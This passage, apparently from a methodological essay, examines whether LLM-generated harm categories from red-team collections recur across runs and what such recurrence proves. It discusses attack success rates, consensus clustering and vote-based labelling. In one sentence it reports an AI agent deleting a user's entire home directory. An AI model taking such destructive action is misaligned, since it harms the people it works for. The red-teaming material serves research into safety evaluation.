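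In *Organization Matters* (2025), another interview study, more than half of the participants had been red-teaming for less than a year. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most red-teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of law, ethics, history, language and culture. A professional swindler who knows which stories make bank customers comply would write different attacks from a computer science doctoral student who knows which wording makes a model comply.

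Alvarado Garcia and colleagues stress that red-team datasets don't capture naturally occurring activity, because their makers design prompts to provoke failures. Twenty of the study's 22 participants described red-teaming as a search through possible prompts, with success rate, coverage and diversity as the main measures of quality. A maker who wants diversity will add attacks in thinly covered areas, so a category can be large because someone filled a gap. In that case, the number of attacks in it doesn't show how often people try them elsewhere.

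A category that recurs across several datasets can be more convincing than one that recurs across runs on a single dataset, but the datasets may share prompts. Ten of the 22 participants had reused existing datasets instead of making their own, and new collections are sometimes built from older ones. BeaverTails, a widely used set of about 30,000 questions and answers, drew on existing sets of prompts that bypass safeguards. If five collections draw on the same source, a category found in all five may have entered the data only once. Before counting datasets as separate evidence, an analyst should trace where their prompts came from and remove the shared ones.

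Some datasets are closer to ordinary use. One participant had collected discussions from an online community whose members were trying to "tame" a social chatbot, and another studied real conversations between people and a chatbot. A category that appears both in data like this and in a commissioned exercise has better support, because the organizers' instructions can't explain why it appears in both.

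### From an attack to a harm

For a category to show a risk in use, the attacks in it must work and their success must hurt someone. A rough formula separates the quantities involved:

expected harm = attempts in use × share that succeed × average harm per success

The size of a category in a red-team collection is the number of attempts made in the exercise, not how often they succeeded or how much harm they could do. Suppose one category has 500 attacks, of which 2% succeed, and another has 20 attacks, of which 50% succeed. Both contain ten successes, although the first is 25 times as large. If the first is about rude poems and the second is about stealing people's savings, the second matters far more.

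A category could recur in every run even if hardly any of its attacks worked. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, only about 3% of attempts succeeded. Success rates also differ between models. In the simulation by Feffer and colleagues, the most detailed autonomy attacks succeeded 21% of the time against one model from Mistral and 10% against an older, smaller model. A taxonomy that pools attacks on several models can hide that a harm affects only some of them.

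"Success" usually means a judge considered the model's answer harmful. Feffer and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash score each answer from 1 to 10 and counted a score of 6 or more as a success. A script for defrauding bank customers could pass that test without reaching a customer. Whether it leads to a loss depends on facts that red-team records don't contain: whether a criminal wants it, whether it works better than scripts that are already easy to find, and whether the bank stops the payment.

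Red-teaming exercises also take place under different conditions from ordinary use. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red-teaming as people interacting with AI systems under controlled or "challenge" conditions, where organizers need rules for deciding which outputs count as violations. It also notes that some harms, for instance in education or healthcare, may emerge gradually. Of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 worked on single prompts instead of longer conversations. A harm that develops over months of conversation is unlikely to appear in such data, and if it doesn't appear, rerunning the model on that data won't reveal it.

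Evidence for harm in use has to come from outside the collection. Hennig recommends comparing clusters with information that wasn't used to form them. For example, a company that groups customers by the products they like can check whether the groups also differ in age or household size. For "fraud against older people", that information would come from complaints to banks, police records or reports of incidents involving AI. If these records describe the same method, and the method works against systems that people use, the category has support that reruns can't provide.

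This comparison is less independent if the same language model assigns both the attacks and the incident reports to categories, because a tendency to label ambiguous cases "fraud" would be enough to produce a match. People who haven't seen the generated taxonomy should therefore label at least a sample of the incidents.

### The weight that recurrence can bear

Further reruns can add only a little confidence that a recurring category shows a real risk. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst is 80% confident that the category marks a distinct group of texts. If it does, there is a 60% chance that attackers outside the exercise do the same thing, and if they do, a 50% chance that this causes harm in use. The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24%. Even if reruns made the analyst certain that the group was distinct, that chance would rise only to 30%.

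Even if more reruns and better tests of structure made the analyst certain about the texts, the result would rise only to 30%. Incident records that raised the last figure from 50% to 90% would raise the result to 43%. Once a category has recurred in a reasonable number of varied runs, checking it against outside evidence is probably a better use of time than rerunning the pipeline.

A risk can be real even when the recurrence of its category isn't good evidence for it. Criminals do defraud older people, and a labelling model may list elder fraud because its training data included real cases, even if the red-team collection has no distinct group of such attacks. The category is then correct, but the evidence for it comes from the training data rather than the attacks. A developer who cited the red-team exercise as proof of the risk would be wrong about what the exercise found.

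How much recurrence matters also depends on what the taxonomy is for. Hennig distinguishes "realist" aims, where clusters should correspond to a real structure, from "constructive" aims, where people divide data for a practical reason. A company that uses harm categories to send attacks to the right specialists has a constructive aim. It needs categories that its staff can apply consistently, and it can tolerate some arbitrary boundaries. A list of the main dangers of AI systems has a realist aim, and arbitrary boundaries are a serious problem there because readers will take each entry for a separate danger.

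Recurrence across seeds, prompts and models by itself supports only a modest claim, such as "this pipeline consistently separates a group of attacks on older people in this collection". Showing that criminals use AI systems in this way, or that older people lose money as a result, requires evidence about actual criminal use and losses.

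## What can be concluded when the categories do not recur

Suppose a second run on the same red-team collection returns 17 harm categories instead of 12. "Fraud against older people" is gone, and "impersonation scams" is new. The first taxonomy still has some use, because the attacks are the same and some statements about them never depended on how the pipeline grouped them.

### Moved boundaries and lost coverage

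When a category disappears, its attacks may have moved to other categories that still describe them, which is a boundary change. If no category in the new taxonomy mentions that kind of attack, the taxonomy has lost coverage, which is more serious.

Suppose the first run had 40 attacks in "fraud against older people", and the second run has 28 of them in "financial fraud" and 12 in "impersonation scams". Only the boundaries have moved, because both headings fit and a reader would expect to find such attacks under them. Suppose the first run also had a category of six requests for help growing a dangerous pathogen, and in the second run four of these are unassigned and two are in "requests for scientific information". The second taxonomy has lost coverage of this harm, even though two of the six attacks still have a category.

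An analyst can tell the two cases apart by looking up which categories now contain the attacks from each vanished category and reading those categories' definitions. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) describes a useful standard called label fidelity, under which a reader who goes from a category's label to its texts should be surprised as little as possible. A pathogen request under "requests for scientific information" would surprise most readers. The adjusted Rand index can't separate the two cases, because six attacks in a collection of 10,000 barely affect it.

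Whether coverage is lost can also depend on what the reader wants to know. If "fraud against older people" is absorbed into two broader fraud categories, a bank's fraud department loses little, but a charity for older people loses the one category it was looking for.

In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) gave eight models the same 15 workplace interviews from each of six projects, and each model drew up its own category system for each project. The average number of specific categories ranged from 15 for GPT-4.1 to 25 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one project, Claude Opus 4.8 divided remarks about workload into five categories: overall sustainability, working hours, causes of workload, protected time and recovery, and stress or energy. GPT-4.1 used three: intensity and sustainability, setting priorities and allocating tasks, and fragmentation and task switching.

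Much of this difference looks like a change in where the models draw category boundaries, since both have a category that fits complaints about an unsustainable workload. But only Opus has a category for recovery, and only GPT-4.1 has one for task switching. The names alone don't show whether remarks on these subjects went into another suitable category or into none.

The models then applied their categories to all 13,166 passages from 668 interviews. The share of passages that received at least one category ranged from 61% for GPT-4.1 to 75% for Claude Sonnet 5. Having more categories didn't reliably increase this share. DeepSeek's 25 categories covered 66% of passages, while Opus's 22 covered 74%. These percentages are only a rough guide to how much the categories missed, because a passage counted as covered even if it went into a leftover category for relevant remarks that fitted nowhere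 else, and as uncovered even if the model skipped it by accident. Each model also created only one category system per project, so part of the difference between models may be due to chance.

An unstable taxonomy doesn't necessarily have worse coverage. Korenčić and colleagues compared the two properties in older topic-finding methods that don't use language models. They built 80 sets of ten models, each set with a different method or number of topics, and checked how many known topics the models found. The correlation between stability and coverage was −0.09 for news articles and 0.10 for biological texts, neither clearly different from zero. Models with more topics tended to be less stable but covered more of the known topics.

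In the news articles, increasing the number of LDA topics from 50 to 200 raised the share of known topics it found from 40% to 49% among the most common quarter, and from none to 34% among the rarest quarter. A program that can form only a few topics does best by forming ones that cover many texts. The exact figures don't apply to language models, but an analyst who reduces the number of harm categories until reruns agree may get that agreement by dropping the rare harms.

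### Which claims survive a regrouping

This table runs roughly from claims that don't depend on the taxonomy to those that depend on it most:

| Claim | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some attacks ask for scripts to defraud older people | The attacks alone |
| Share | Fraud makes up 18% of attacks | The boundaries of one category |
| Ranking | Fraud is the most common harm | The boundaries of all the large categories |
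| Trend between two generated taxonomies | Fraud has doubled since spring | The boundaries in both taxonomies |
| Novelty | No earlier taxonomy includes this harm | How finely the new and old taxonomies divide harms |
| Number | There are 12 kinds of harm | The level of detail of the whole taxonomy |
| Absence | Nobody asked about pathogens | Whether the run would have given such attacks a category |

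Examples are enough to show that attacks of a certain kind exist. In the Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues studied, one user reported that an AI agent had deleted their entire home directory. That post is in the collection whether its category is "runaway autonomous agent actions" or "tool-calling errors". Examples can also establish a minimum count. If a person reads 40 attacks and confirms that each asks for help defrauding older people, then at least 40 attacks do so under any taxonomy. The examples should be the original texts, because a model's summaries can change between runs.

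A category's share of cases is less secure, and the presence of a category does not show that the harm is common. *LLM-TA* (2025) used a language model to find themes in interviews with parents of children with a heart condition. One theme was the financial challenge of care, which the parents had rarely mentioned. Another was relief at getting a diagnosis after a health crisis. An expert reviewer objected that this theme gave too much weight to cases of cardiac arrest. Most parents whose children had been diagnosed by chance reported more anxiety, not relief. Dramatic red-team attacks could likewise get their own category while more common ones are grouped under a broad heading.

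A ranking is fragile when the categories' shares are close. Rowe and colleagues assigned 16% of their posts to AI hallucinations and inaccuracies and 14% to psychological distress. The hallucinations category includes failures to follow instructions, which another run could reasonably place under technical glitches. If posts included only because of such failures account for more than two of the 16 percentage points, moving them would put psychological distress ahead.

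When two generated taxonomies are compared over time, a change in the categories can also look like a change in what they count, as it can in death statistics. In 1999 the United States began classifying causes of death under ICD-10, the tenth revision of an international list. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, found that the new rules made influenza and pneumonia about 30% less likely to be selected as the underlying cause. In Washington State, recorded deaths from these diseases fell from 1,717 in 1998 to 1,258 in 1999, an apparent drop of 27%. But the new rules would have counted only about 1,200 of the 1998 deaths, so under a consistent definition deaths rose by about 5%.

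Statisticians could make this correction because they had a ratio for converting between the two revisions. An analyst with separate harm taxonomies for spring and autumn can get such a ratio only by sorting the same attacks under both. Rowe and colleagues avoid the problem in their trends by assigning all 18 months of posts to one taxonomy. They also suggest that product teams could run the pipeline regularly to spot emerging subcategories. If each run generates a new taxonomy, some of the subcategories that seem to emerge will be false alarms. A category that appears in 30% of runs has a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% chance of being absent in May and present in June, even if nothing has changed.

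Egami and colleagues warn that analysts who use the same texts to discover categories and to measure an effect can mistake noise for a real difference. For instance, someone who tries several taxonomies may settle on the one in which attacks on two AI models look most different. The researchers recommend discovering the categories in some of the texts and measuring the difference in the rest.

Whether a harm counts as new depends on how detailed both the new and the old taxonomies are. Rowe and colleagues report that grief over discontinued AI companions has no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. The posts about this grief would still exist if a rerun had filed them under emotional dependence on AI, but the list would have had a more familiar heading and nobody would have reported a new harm.

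The number of categories depends heavily on procedure. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a person found 19 themes where the model-based workflow found 10. The paper suggests that this may be partly because the workflow compares each new item with the themes it already has, so early themes may absorb later items that a person would have kept apart.

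The riskiest claim is that a harm is absent, especially if the harm is rare. Clio can't reliably detect rare behaviours, and Rowe and colleagues found posts on some expert-listed harms, but too few for those harms to get their own categories.

### Harms that only some runs find

If a category surfaces in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all miss it is:

chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

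The probability of missing a category that appears in 30% of runs is 0.7 after one run, 0.17 after five and 0.03 after ten. For a category that appears in 5% of runs, it is 0.95, 0.77 and 0.60. Ten runs are therefore enough to find most categories that appear in 30% of runs, but not most of those that appear in 5%.

The formula overestimates the chance of finding a category if the runs tend to miss the same categories. Suppose the 30% arises because three of ten equally good prompts always produce the category and the other seven never do. An analyst who picks one prompt at random and runs it ten times still has a 70% chance of missing the category, whereas running each of the ten prompts once would always find it. Varying the prompt and the model is therefore better than changing only the seed when the aim is to find rare harms.

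Software testing provides data on how quickly repeated runs find new flaws. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that lists suspicious places in a program's code and has a model judge whether each is a real flaw. Ten identical runs reported between 125 and 147 flaws each and 243 different ones in total. Of these, 56 appeared in every run and 55 appeared in only one. On average, three runs found 76% of the total and five found 86%.

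A single run found about 55% of the total. If every flaw had the same 55% chance of appearing in each run, three runs would have found about 91%. The real figure is lower because some flaws appear nearly every time and others hardly ever, so later runs add less than the average suggests. Rare harm categories probably behave the same way.

In 98% of the cases where a run left out a finding that another run had reported, the model had looked at that place in the code and judged it a false alarm. A harm category could similarly disappear if the model reads the relevant attacks but decides that they don't need their own heading.

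The system also missed some flaws that more runs would not find. It left fourteen off the list of suspicious places, eight of them because it had no rule for that type of flaw. In the formula, p is 0 for these flaws, so the chance of missing them stays at 1 however many runs there are. A pipeline that filters out short attacks before they reach the model would likewise miss, on every run, any harm that appears only in short attacks.

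### Keeping every category or only those that recur

An analyst with several runs can keep every category that appears in at least one run (the union) or only those that appear in all of them (the intersection). The union misses fewer harms but contains more false leads.

Keeping only what every run finds (the intersection) can miss most real errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested four versions of a method for detecting errors in AI answers about heart disease. A single run caught 36 to 41% of 59 confirmed errors, and three runs together (the union) caught 71 to 80%. Only five or six errors turned up in all three runs, so the intersection would have caught about 8 to 10%. Even the union figures may be too high, because the researchers looked for errors only in answers to questions that the method had flagged.

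The intersection did much better in the code scans by Tal and colleagues. Keeping only findings that appeared in all five runs would have removed most of those not on the reference list and kept most of those on it. The two studies differ in how reliably correct findings recur. Nobody has measured this for harm categories, so there is no good basis for assuming that it is safe to keep only the categories that appear in every run.

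Requiring agreement between different models can also discard real findings. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran a search for security flaws twice with each of 24 model configurations. Together they found 265 confirmed flaws, but the best configuration found only 160. Of the 265 flaws, 38 were each found by only one model, so a rule that required a second model to agree would have dropped them.

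A common compromise is to keep categories that recur in at least half the runs, as Jain and colleagues do by default. This rule tends to drop rare harms, and it drops them more often as the number of runs grows. A category that appears in 30% of runs has a 26% chance of reaching the threshold with six runs, 15% with ten and 5% with twenty. If the union of all runs is kept instead, the same category becomes more likely to survive with more runs.

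The main drawback of taking the union of categories from all runs is the extra reading time. Suppose each of ten runs adds three categories that no other run produces. Checking 20 attacks from each of the 30 categories, at one minute per attack, takes ten hours. That is little time to spend if one of them is the pathogen category. But an analyst who publishes all 30 unchecked leaves the checking to readers, who can't tell which categories are mistakes.

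Recurrence is still useful for deciding what to check first. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) had models draft security requirements for software and found that runs agreed more on valid requirements than on invented ones. A harm category that appears in eight runs out of ten is probably more worth checking than one that appears once. But for a possible catastrophe, a single appearance is enough reason to spend 20 minutes reading the attacks.

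### Lists made by people vary too

Defenders of generated taxonomies can object that human experts don't produce the same list of hazards twice either. A study of two hospital teams that used failure mode and effects analysis supports this objection. In this method, a team maps a process, lists what could go wrong at each step, and scores each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. It then multiplies the three scores to decide which failures to address first.

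In 2009, two teams from hospitals in the same English health service trust separately analyzed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarizes the first paper on the exercise. Each team listed about 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. They did not agree on the top five, and their total risk scores were 1,165 and 4,518.

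If the two teams' lists are treated as two runs, their theme churn is 1 − 34/100 = 0.66, similar to the steadier models in the customer-feedback experiment. The comparison is rough, because the hospital lists were at least ten times as long and the researchers didn't match failures with embeddings. As with generated taxonomies, the broad outline was more stable than the details. Both teams identified the same main steps of prescribing, giving and monitoring the drugs.

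Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the teams' lists with 22 incidents that staff at the two hospitals had reported over three years. Thirteen were of types the teams had foreseen. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route. Neither team had listed omitted doses, although these were the most commonly reported failure, so even the combined list of about 83 failures would have missed them.

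The incident reports are an imperfect standard because there were only 22, and hospital staff report few of the things that go wrong. In one comparison that Shebl and colleagues cite, reporting systems recorded about 6% of the harmful events that a review of patient records found. Omitted doses may be reported often partly because they are easy to notice. But they did happen, so a complete list of possible failures should have included them.

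Given the hospital study, it is unfair to reject a generated taxonomy just because a second run differs while accepting an expert list that one team drew up once. But it is no safer to rely on a single run for a ranking or for a claim that something is absent. Shebl and colleagues concluded from their results that hospitals should not rely solely on the method they studied, and people should not rely solely on a language model either.

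The researchers attributed the differences between the teams to their members' experience, knowledge and perceptions, so combining the two lists brings together what different people know. Combining two runs of one model with the same prompt probably adds less, because the runs draw on the same training and differ mainly by chance.

Human teams also have a better reason for not repeating the work. The hospital researchers estimated that a typical analysis of this kind takes 96 hours of staff time. Regenerating the Reddit taxonomy would take little staff time by comparison.

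## Combining many runs and fixing the categories

An analyst whose harm categories change between runs can combine many runs into one taxonomy, or fix one taxonomy in place and only sort new attacks into its categories. Combining runs averages out random variation but not the errors that all runs share. Fixing the taxonomy makes later counts comparable but preserves any gaps it already has.

### Consensus clustering

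In consensus clustering, the analyst records the share of runs that put each pair of attacks in the same group, regardless of what the groups are called. *Multiple kernel learning for integrative consensus clustering of omic datasets* explains that the method began as a test of robustness, in which researchers cluster many random subsets of the data to see whether the same structure returns. The analyst can also use the table of shares to build consensus categories from what many runs have in common.

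Suppose five runs sort five attacks: a phishing email (1), a fake investment offer (2), a script for defrauding elderly bank customers (3), threats to care-home residents (4) and bullying messages for a classmate (5).

| Runs | Groups |
|---|---|
| First, second and fourth | {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} |
| Third | {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} |
| Fifth | {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5} |

Attacks 1 and 2 share a group in all five runs, attacks 1 and 3 in three of them, and so on:

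| | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack 2 | | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack 3 | | | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Attack 4 | | | | 0.8 |

The analyst then uses this table to cluster the attacks, repeatedly merging the two groups with the highest average share. Attacks 1 and 2 merge first, at 1.0, then attacks 4 and 5, at 0.8. Attack 3 has an average share of 0.6 with the first pair and 0.3 with the second, so it joins the first. The two remaining groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, have an average share of 0.1.

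Merging still needs a stopping rule. *TriTopic*, the topic-modelling program from 2026, keeps the partition with the highest average adjusted Rand index against the individual runs. In the example, the two-group partition scores 0.65, compared with 0.51 if attack 3 stays on its own.

The final categories are the same as in three of the five runs. The table is more informative than these categories because it shows that attack 3 is a borderline case.

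Averaging fails when the runs sort by different criteria. The four attacks, for example, could be grouped by subject, technique or victim, and each pair had exactly one of these in common. If a third of the runs use each criterion, every pair is grouped together in a third of the runs, so the table shows no groups even though each run produced a sensible taxonomy. An analyst should therefore first check whether the runs fall into distinct clusters, and combine only runs from the same cluster.

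The table also grows quickly. Anthropic's 38,961 red-team attacks form about 759 million pairs, so an analyst may have to work with a sample.

Consensus clustering can also suggest groups that aren't there. *M3C*, a paper on medical data, reports that a widely used version of the method is biased towards larger numbers of groups. It reanalysed prominent studies, mostly from a large cancer genetics project, and found two cases where researchers had reported groupings that were not statistically significant. To correct the bias, it proposes comparing the results with those from simulated data that has no groups.

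Consensus groups have no names, so a labelling model still has to name them, and its wording can vary as before. Jain and colleagues avoid this step by merging themes from different runs when their descriptions are similar, but then the result depends on the matching. They report that the theme "Creative Liberation" appeared with GPT-4o and Claude but not among Gemini's consensus themes. However, Gemini's list includes "Overcoming Creative Blocks", about a client who overcame perfectionism and began to paint, and GPT-4o's version of "Creative Liberation" has almost the same name, "Overcoming Creative and Emotional Blocks". The apparent difference between models probably comes from the matching rather than the interview.

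### What ensembles did for older topic models

Researchers combined repeated runs long before language models wrote the categories. *How Many Topics?* (Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham, 2014) used stability to choose the number of topics, k, for non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which describes each topic by a set of word weights.

For each number of topics k from 2 to 12, they built one reference set of topics from the whole collection and 100 more sets, each from a random sample of 80% of the documents. They matched the topics in each sample to the reference topics and compared the 20 most typical words of each matched pair, giving extra weight to words near the top. The average agreement is the stability of that k, and a peak in the plot of stability against k suggests a suitable number of topics.

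Stability peaked at five topics for BBC news articles from five sections. For Guardian articles from six sections, it peaked at six topics and again at three, where books, fashion and music merged into one topic and politics and business into another. One collection can therefore have several stable levels of detail. For BBC articles on five sports, the highest peak was at four topics because the two smallest sports, athletics and tennis, had merged. Choosing the most stable number of harm categories could merge two rare harms in the same way.

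Several collections were also highly stable at k = 2. Greene and colleagues found that this usually meant one small outlier topic and one large topic for everything else. As a baseline, they generated 500 random documents, whose stability curve showed no strong peak.

*Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (Belford, Mac Namee and Greene, 2017) ran both LDA and NMF 100 times on each of the same eight collections and two more. On New York Times articles from 2003, none of the 4,950 possible pairs of LDA runs assigned the articles to topics identically, compared with 0.4% of the NMF pairs.

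They then tested three remedies for NMF. The simplest replaces the random starting values with values calculated from the data. The second, a basic ensemble, collects the topics from 100 random runs in one table and applies NMF to that table to get the final topics. The third, K-Fold, also combines 100 models, but builds each one from calculated starting values and a different 90% of the documents.

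This table gives results for two collections. The first number in each cell is the agreement between runs on the topics' most typical words, and the second is the agreement with human labels:

| Method | New York Times, 1999 | Posts from 20 newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.65 / 0.48 |
| NMF, random start | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.47 |
| NMF, calculated start | 1.00 / 0.49 | 0.81 / 0.49 |
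| Basic ensemble | 0.82 / 0.51 | 0.86 / 0.48 |
| K-Fold ensemble | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.93 / 0.48 |

The remedies made the topics much more stable but hardly more accurate. On the 1999 articles, NMF with a calculated starting point produced the same topics every time but matched the human labels worst. LDA matched them best, although it was among the least stable methods. Belford and colleagues call it "redundant stability" when a method repeatedly returns the same solution regardless of its quality. Across all ten collections, the five methods differed significantly in stability but not in agreement with the labels.

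Belford and colleagues also repeated each complete ensemble 20 times. This check is worth copying because an ensemble of random runs is itself random. On the 1999 articles, even 100 runs did not make the basic ensemble consistent. Repeating the ensemble takes time, though. On the newsgroup posts, one NMF run took 14 seconds and one K-Fold ensemble took about 25 minutes.

*TriTopic* applies consensus clustering to modern embeddings. In its developer's tests on four collections of 1,225 to 2,000 documents, its score against known labels had an average standard deviation of 0.007 across three seeds, compared with 0.026 for BERTopic, 0.021 for LDA and 0.005 for NMF.

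These figures measure the spread of a quality score, not agreement between runs. NMF, which has no consensus step, had the smallest spread, but it matched the labels much less well than *TriTopic* (0.42 compared with 0.58). *TriTopic* was the slowest of the four methods, averaging 65 seconds compared with 11 for BERTopic.

*TriTopic* assigns every document to a topic, whereas BERTopic left out 19% on average. This keeps attacks from being lost among unassigned documents, but it also forces an unusual attack into a category that may not fit, where an analyst looking for new harms is less likely to notice it.

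### Voting on each text

When the categories already exist, an analyst can reduce chance variation by assigning each text to a category several times and taking a vote. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, did this with risks that developers described in their models' documentation on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. GPT-4o assigned each risk to a category three times, and the researchers kept only categories that came up at least twice. They categorized 869 real incidents from a public database the same way. On a sample of 50 risks, the results matched hand-made labels 84% of the time.

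Suppose a model assigns an attack to "fraud" with probability p and to "harassment" otherwise. The chance that "fraud" wins at least two of three votes is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Suppose each run independently assigns an attack to one of two categories and chooses the more likely one with probability p. If p is 0.8, a majority vote of three runs chooses that category 90% of the time. Two single runs would agree 68% of the time, and two separate votes 81% of the time. If p is 0.5, both agreement rates are 50%, so voting doesn't help with the most ambiguous attacks. If an attack fits three categories equally well, the three runs all choose different categories 22% of the time, so no category has a majority.

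A vote also can't correct an error that the model makes every time. Models share many errors, so adding other models to the vote helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

Voting also cannot make up for a missing category. Rao and colleagues sorted the same risks under two expert taxonomies. Google DeepMind's taxonomy has no category for technical failures such as bugs and poor accuracy. Risks that fitted nowhere ended up under "representation and toxicity", which reached 62% of all risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy has a category for technical failures, which received 37% of the risks, while discrimination and toxicity received 44%. A reader who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate how much developers write about toxic output, even though voting had decided every label.

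### Fixing the taxonomy

The most effective way to get the same categories in every run is to reuse a stored set instead of generating new ones. In the customer-feedback experiment, stored categories reduced theme churn from 0.765 to 0.104. But the examples for each theme changed about as much as before. Bagal and colleagues compared the records cited for matching themes in two runs and found an average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) of 0.46 with stored categories and 0.45 without. A reader who judges a harm category by its examples could therefore get a different impression from each report.

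Fixing the taxonomy moves the instability to the step where the taxonomy is built. If ten runs would have given ten different taxonomies, an analyst who keeps the first has picked one by chance. All later reports use that taxonomy, so their agreement with one another is not evidence that it was the right choice. Combining many runs is therefore most useful before the taxonomy is fixed, when it can still change which categories are used.

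A fixed taxonomy can also hide new harms. Suppose it has a category for fraud but none for voice cloning, and attackers begin asking for scripts to use with a relative's cloned voice. The assigning model puts these requests under "fraud", so the chart shows a rise in fraud but not the new method. An option to answer "none of these" helps only if the model uses it, and a model may instead choose a category that nearly fits.

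The assignments can change even when the categories don't, for instance when a provider replaces the model. An analyst can detect this by keeping a few hundred human-labeled attacks and having each new model label them before it is put into use.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) describes a compromise in which models propose additions to a fixed taxonomy and people review them. AIR-BENCH is a safety benchmark of harmful requests used to test whether models refuse. Its 2024 version had four levels of categories drawn from government and company policies, with 314 categories at the lowest level.

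The new version's program searches 16 sources of laws and government policies for relevant clauses. GPT-5.4-mini splits each clause into separate risks. A model then works down the taxonomy from the top and either matches each risk to an existing category or proposes a new one. A second check searches the full taxonomy for duplicates. People see the matches and proposals with the model's reasons. The first update added 21 categories, including the theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks, for a total of 335.

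This keeps old counts comparable because most categories stay the same. But the proposals come from policy clauses rather than attacks, so a harm can enter the taxonomy only after a government has noticed it. A keyword filter also discards clauses that don't mention a known type of harm, such as weapons or fraud, so the most novel ones may never reach the model that proposes categories. The program adds categories only at the lowest level, and people make larger changes by hand. Naphade reports a single update, so it's unknown whether a second run would propose the same 21 categories.

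The same procedure could work with red-team attacks. A model would assign each new attack to an existing category or to "none of these", and a pipeline would regularly look for groups among the leftovers. People should also read a random sample from the existing categories, because the model will assign some new harms to those instead.

### A design with 45 runs

Before fixing a taxonomy, an analyst can measure how much it depends on the seed, the prompt and the model. A manageable design uses five clustering seeds, three paraphrased prompts and three models, in every combination. This gives 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 runs on the same attacks, which form 990 pairs:

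| What differs between the two runs | Calculation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seed | 9 combinations of prompt and model × 10 pairs of seeds | 90 |
| Only the prompt | 15 combinations of seed and model × 3 pairs of prompts | 45 |
| Only the model | 15 combinations of seed and prompt × 3 pairs of models | 45 |
| Two or three of these | The rest | 810 |

The first three rows show the effects of seed, prompt and model separately. Suppose the average adjusted Rand index is 0.80 when only the seed differs, 0.78 when only the prompt differs and 0.55 when only the model differs. The wording of the prompt would then matter about as much as the seed, and the choice of model would matter much more. An average over all 990 pairs would hide this, because in more than four-fifths of them the two runs differ in more than one way.

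The language model's output can vary even when the clustering seed is fixed, so some of the variation between runs that differ only in the prompt is due to chance. To measure this chance variation, the analyst can repeat one run from each of the nine combinations of prompt and model with nothing changed. If the repeats agree with the original runs no better than runs with different prompts agree with each other, there is no evidence that the prompt matters.

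In a pipeline like Clio's, most of the cost comes from generating the summaries, which don't depend on the clustering seed. The analyst can therefore generate nine sets of summaries, one for each combination of prompt and model, and cluster each set five times. The extra repeats need new summaries. Even 45 complete runs may be affordable. Rowe and colleagues spent $127 on generating their Reddit taxonomy and assigning the posts to it, so 45 runs at that price would cost about $5,700, though larger models would cost more.

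The design keeps the attacks fixed. Yi and colleagues suggest rerunning an analysis on bootstrap samples (texts drawn at random with replacement) instead of changing the seed. With red-team data, this would show whether a category depends on a few attacks.

#### A baseline without structure

The agreement scores need a baseline, because k-means can produce stable groups even when the data has no gaps. One option is to draw artificial points from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same average, spread and correlations as the real embeddings, and cluster them with the same five seeds. The correlations matter because k-means tends to cut a stretched cloud in the same place across seeds. If the real attacks score 0.80 and the artificial points score 0.75, most of the stability comes from the shape of the cloud rather than from separate groups.

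Category names need a separate baseline, which the analyst can get by grouping attacks at random and asking the labelling model to name the groups. If "fraud and scams" appears as often for these random groups as for the real ones, its recurrence provides little information about the clustering.

#### Uncertainty over runs

The 90 pairs that differ only in the seed aren't independent, because each of the 45 runs appears in four of them. The method by which Bagal and colleagues leave out one run at a time, called the jackknife, allows for this. With n runs, the standard error is:

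√[(n − 1)/n × ((a₁ − a)² + (a₂ − a)² + … + (aₙ − a)²)]

Here a₁ is the average without the first run, and a is the mean of all n such averages. Suppose we have three runs, and the theme churn between each pair is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Leaving out any run leaves one pair, so the recalculated averages are also 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The standard error is √(2/3 × 0.08) = 0.23. Treating the three pairs as independent would give 0.12, half as large.

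Bagal and colleagues also use the bootstrap, which draws whole runs at random with replacement. If the same run comes up twice, they don't compare it with itself, since that would look like perfect agreement. In the 45-run design, the analyst should apply either method within each combination of prompt and model, so that every combination stays in the calculation.

Neither method shows how a fourth model or prompt would behave, and adding more seeds would not change that. With only three of each, reporting the scores for every pair of models and every pair of prompts is better than giving one interval.

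The same breakdown is useful for single categories. Suppose a category appears in 15 of 45 runs. If it appears occasionally with every model, it is a weak pattern that chance often obscures. If it appears every time with one model and never with the others, the analyst should read the attacks to find out whether the category describes a real pattern in them.

### What a report should publish

Much of this list follows the records that Bagal and colleagues kept, which let them recalculate their results at other matching thresholds without new model calls. A report on generated harm categories should include:

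- how the researchers selected the attacks, removed duplicates and ordered the file, with a digital fingerprint of the file so that others can tell whether they have the same one
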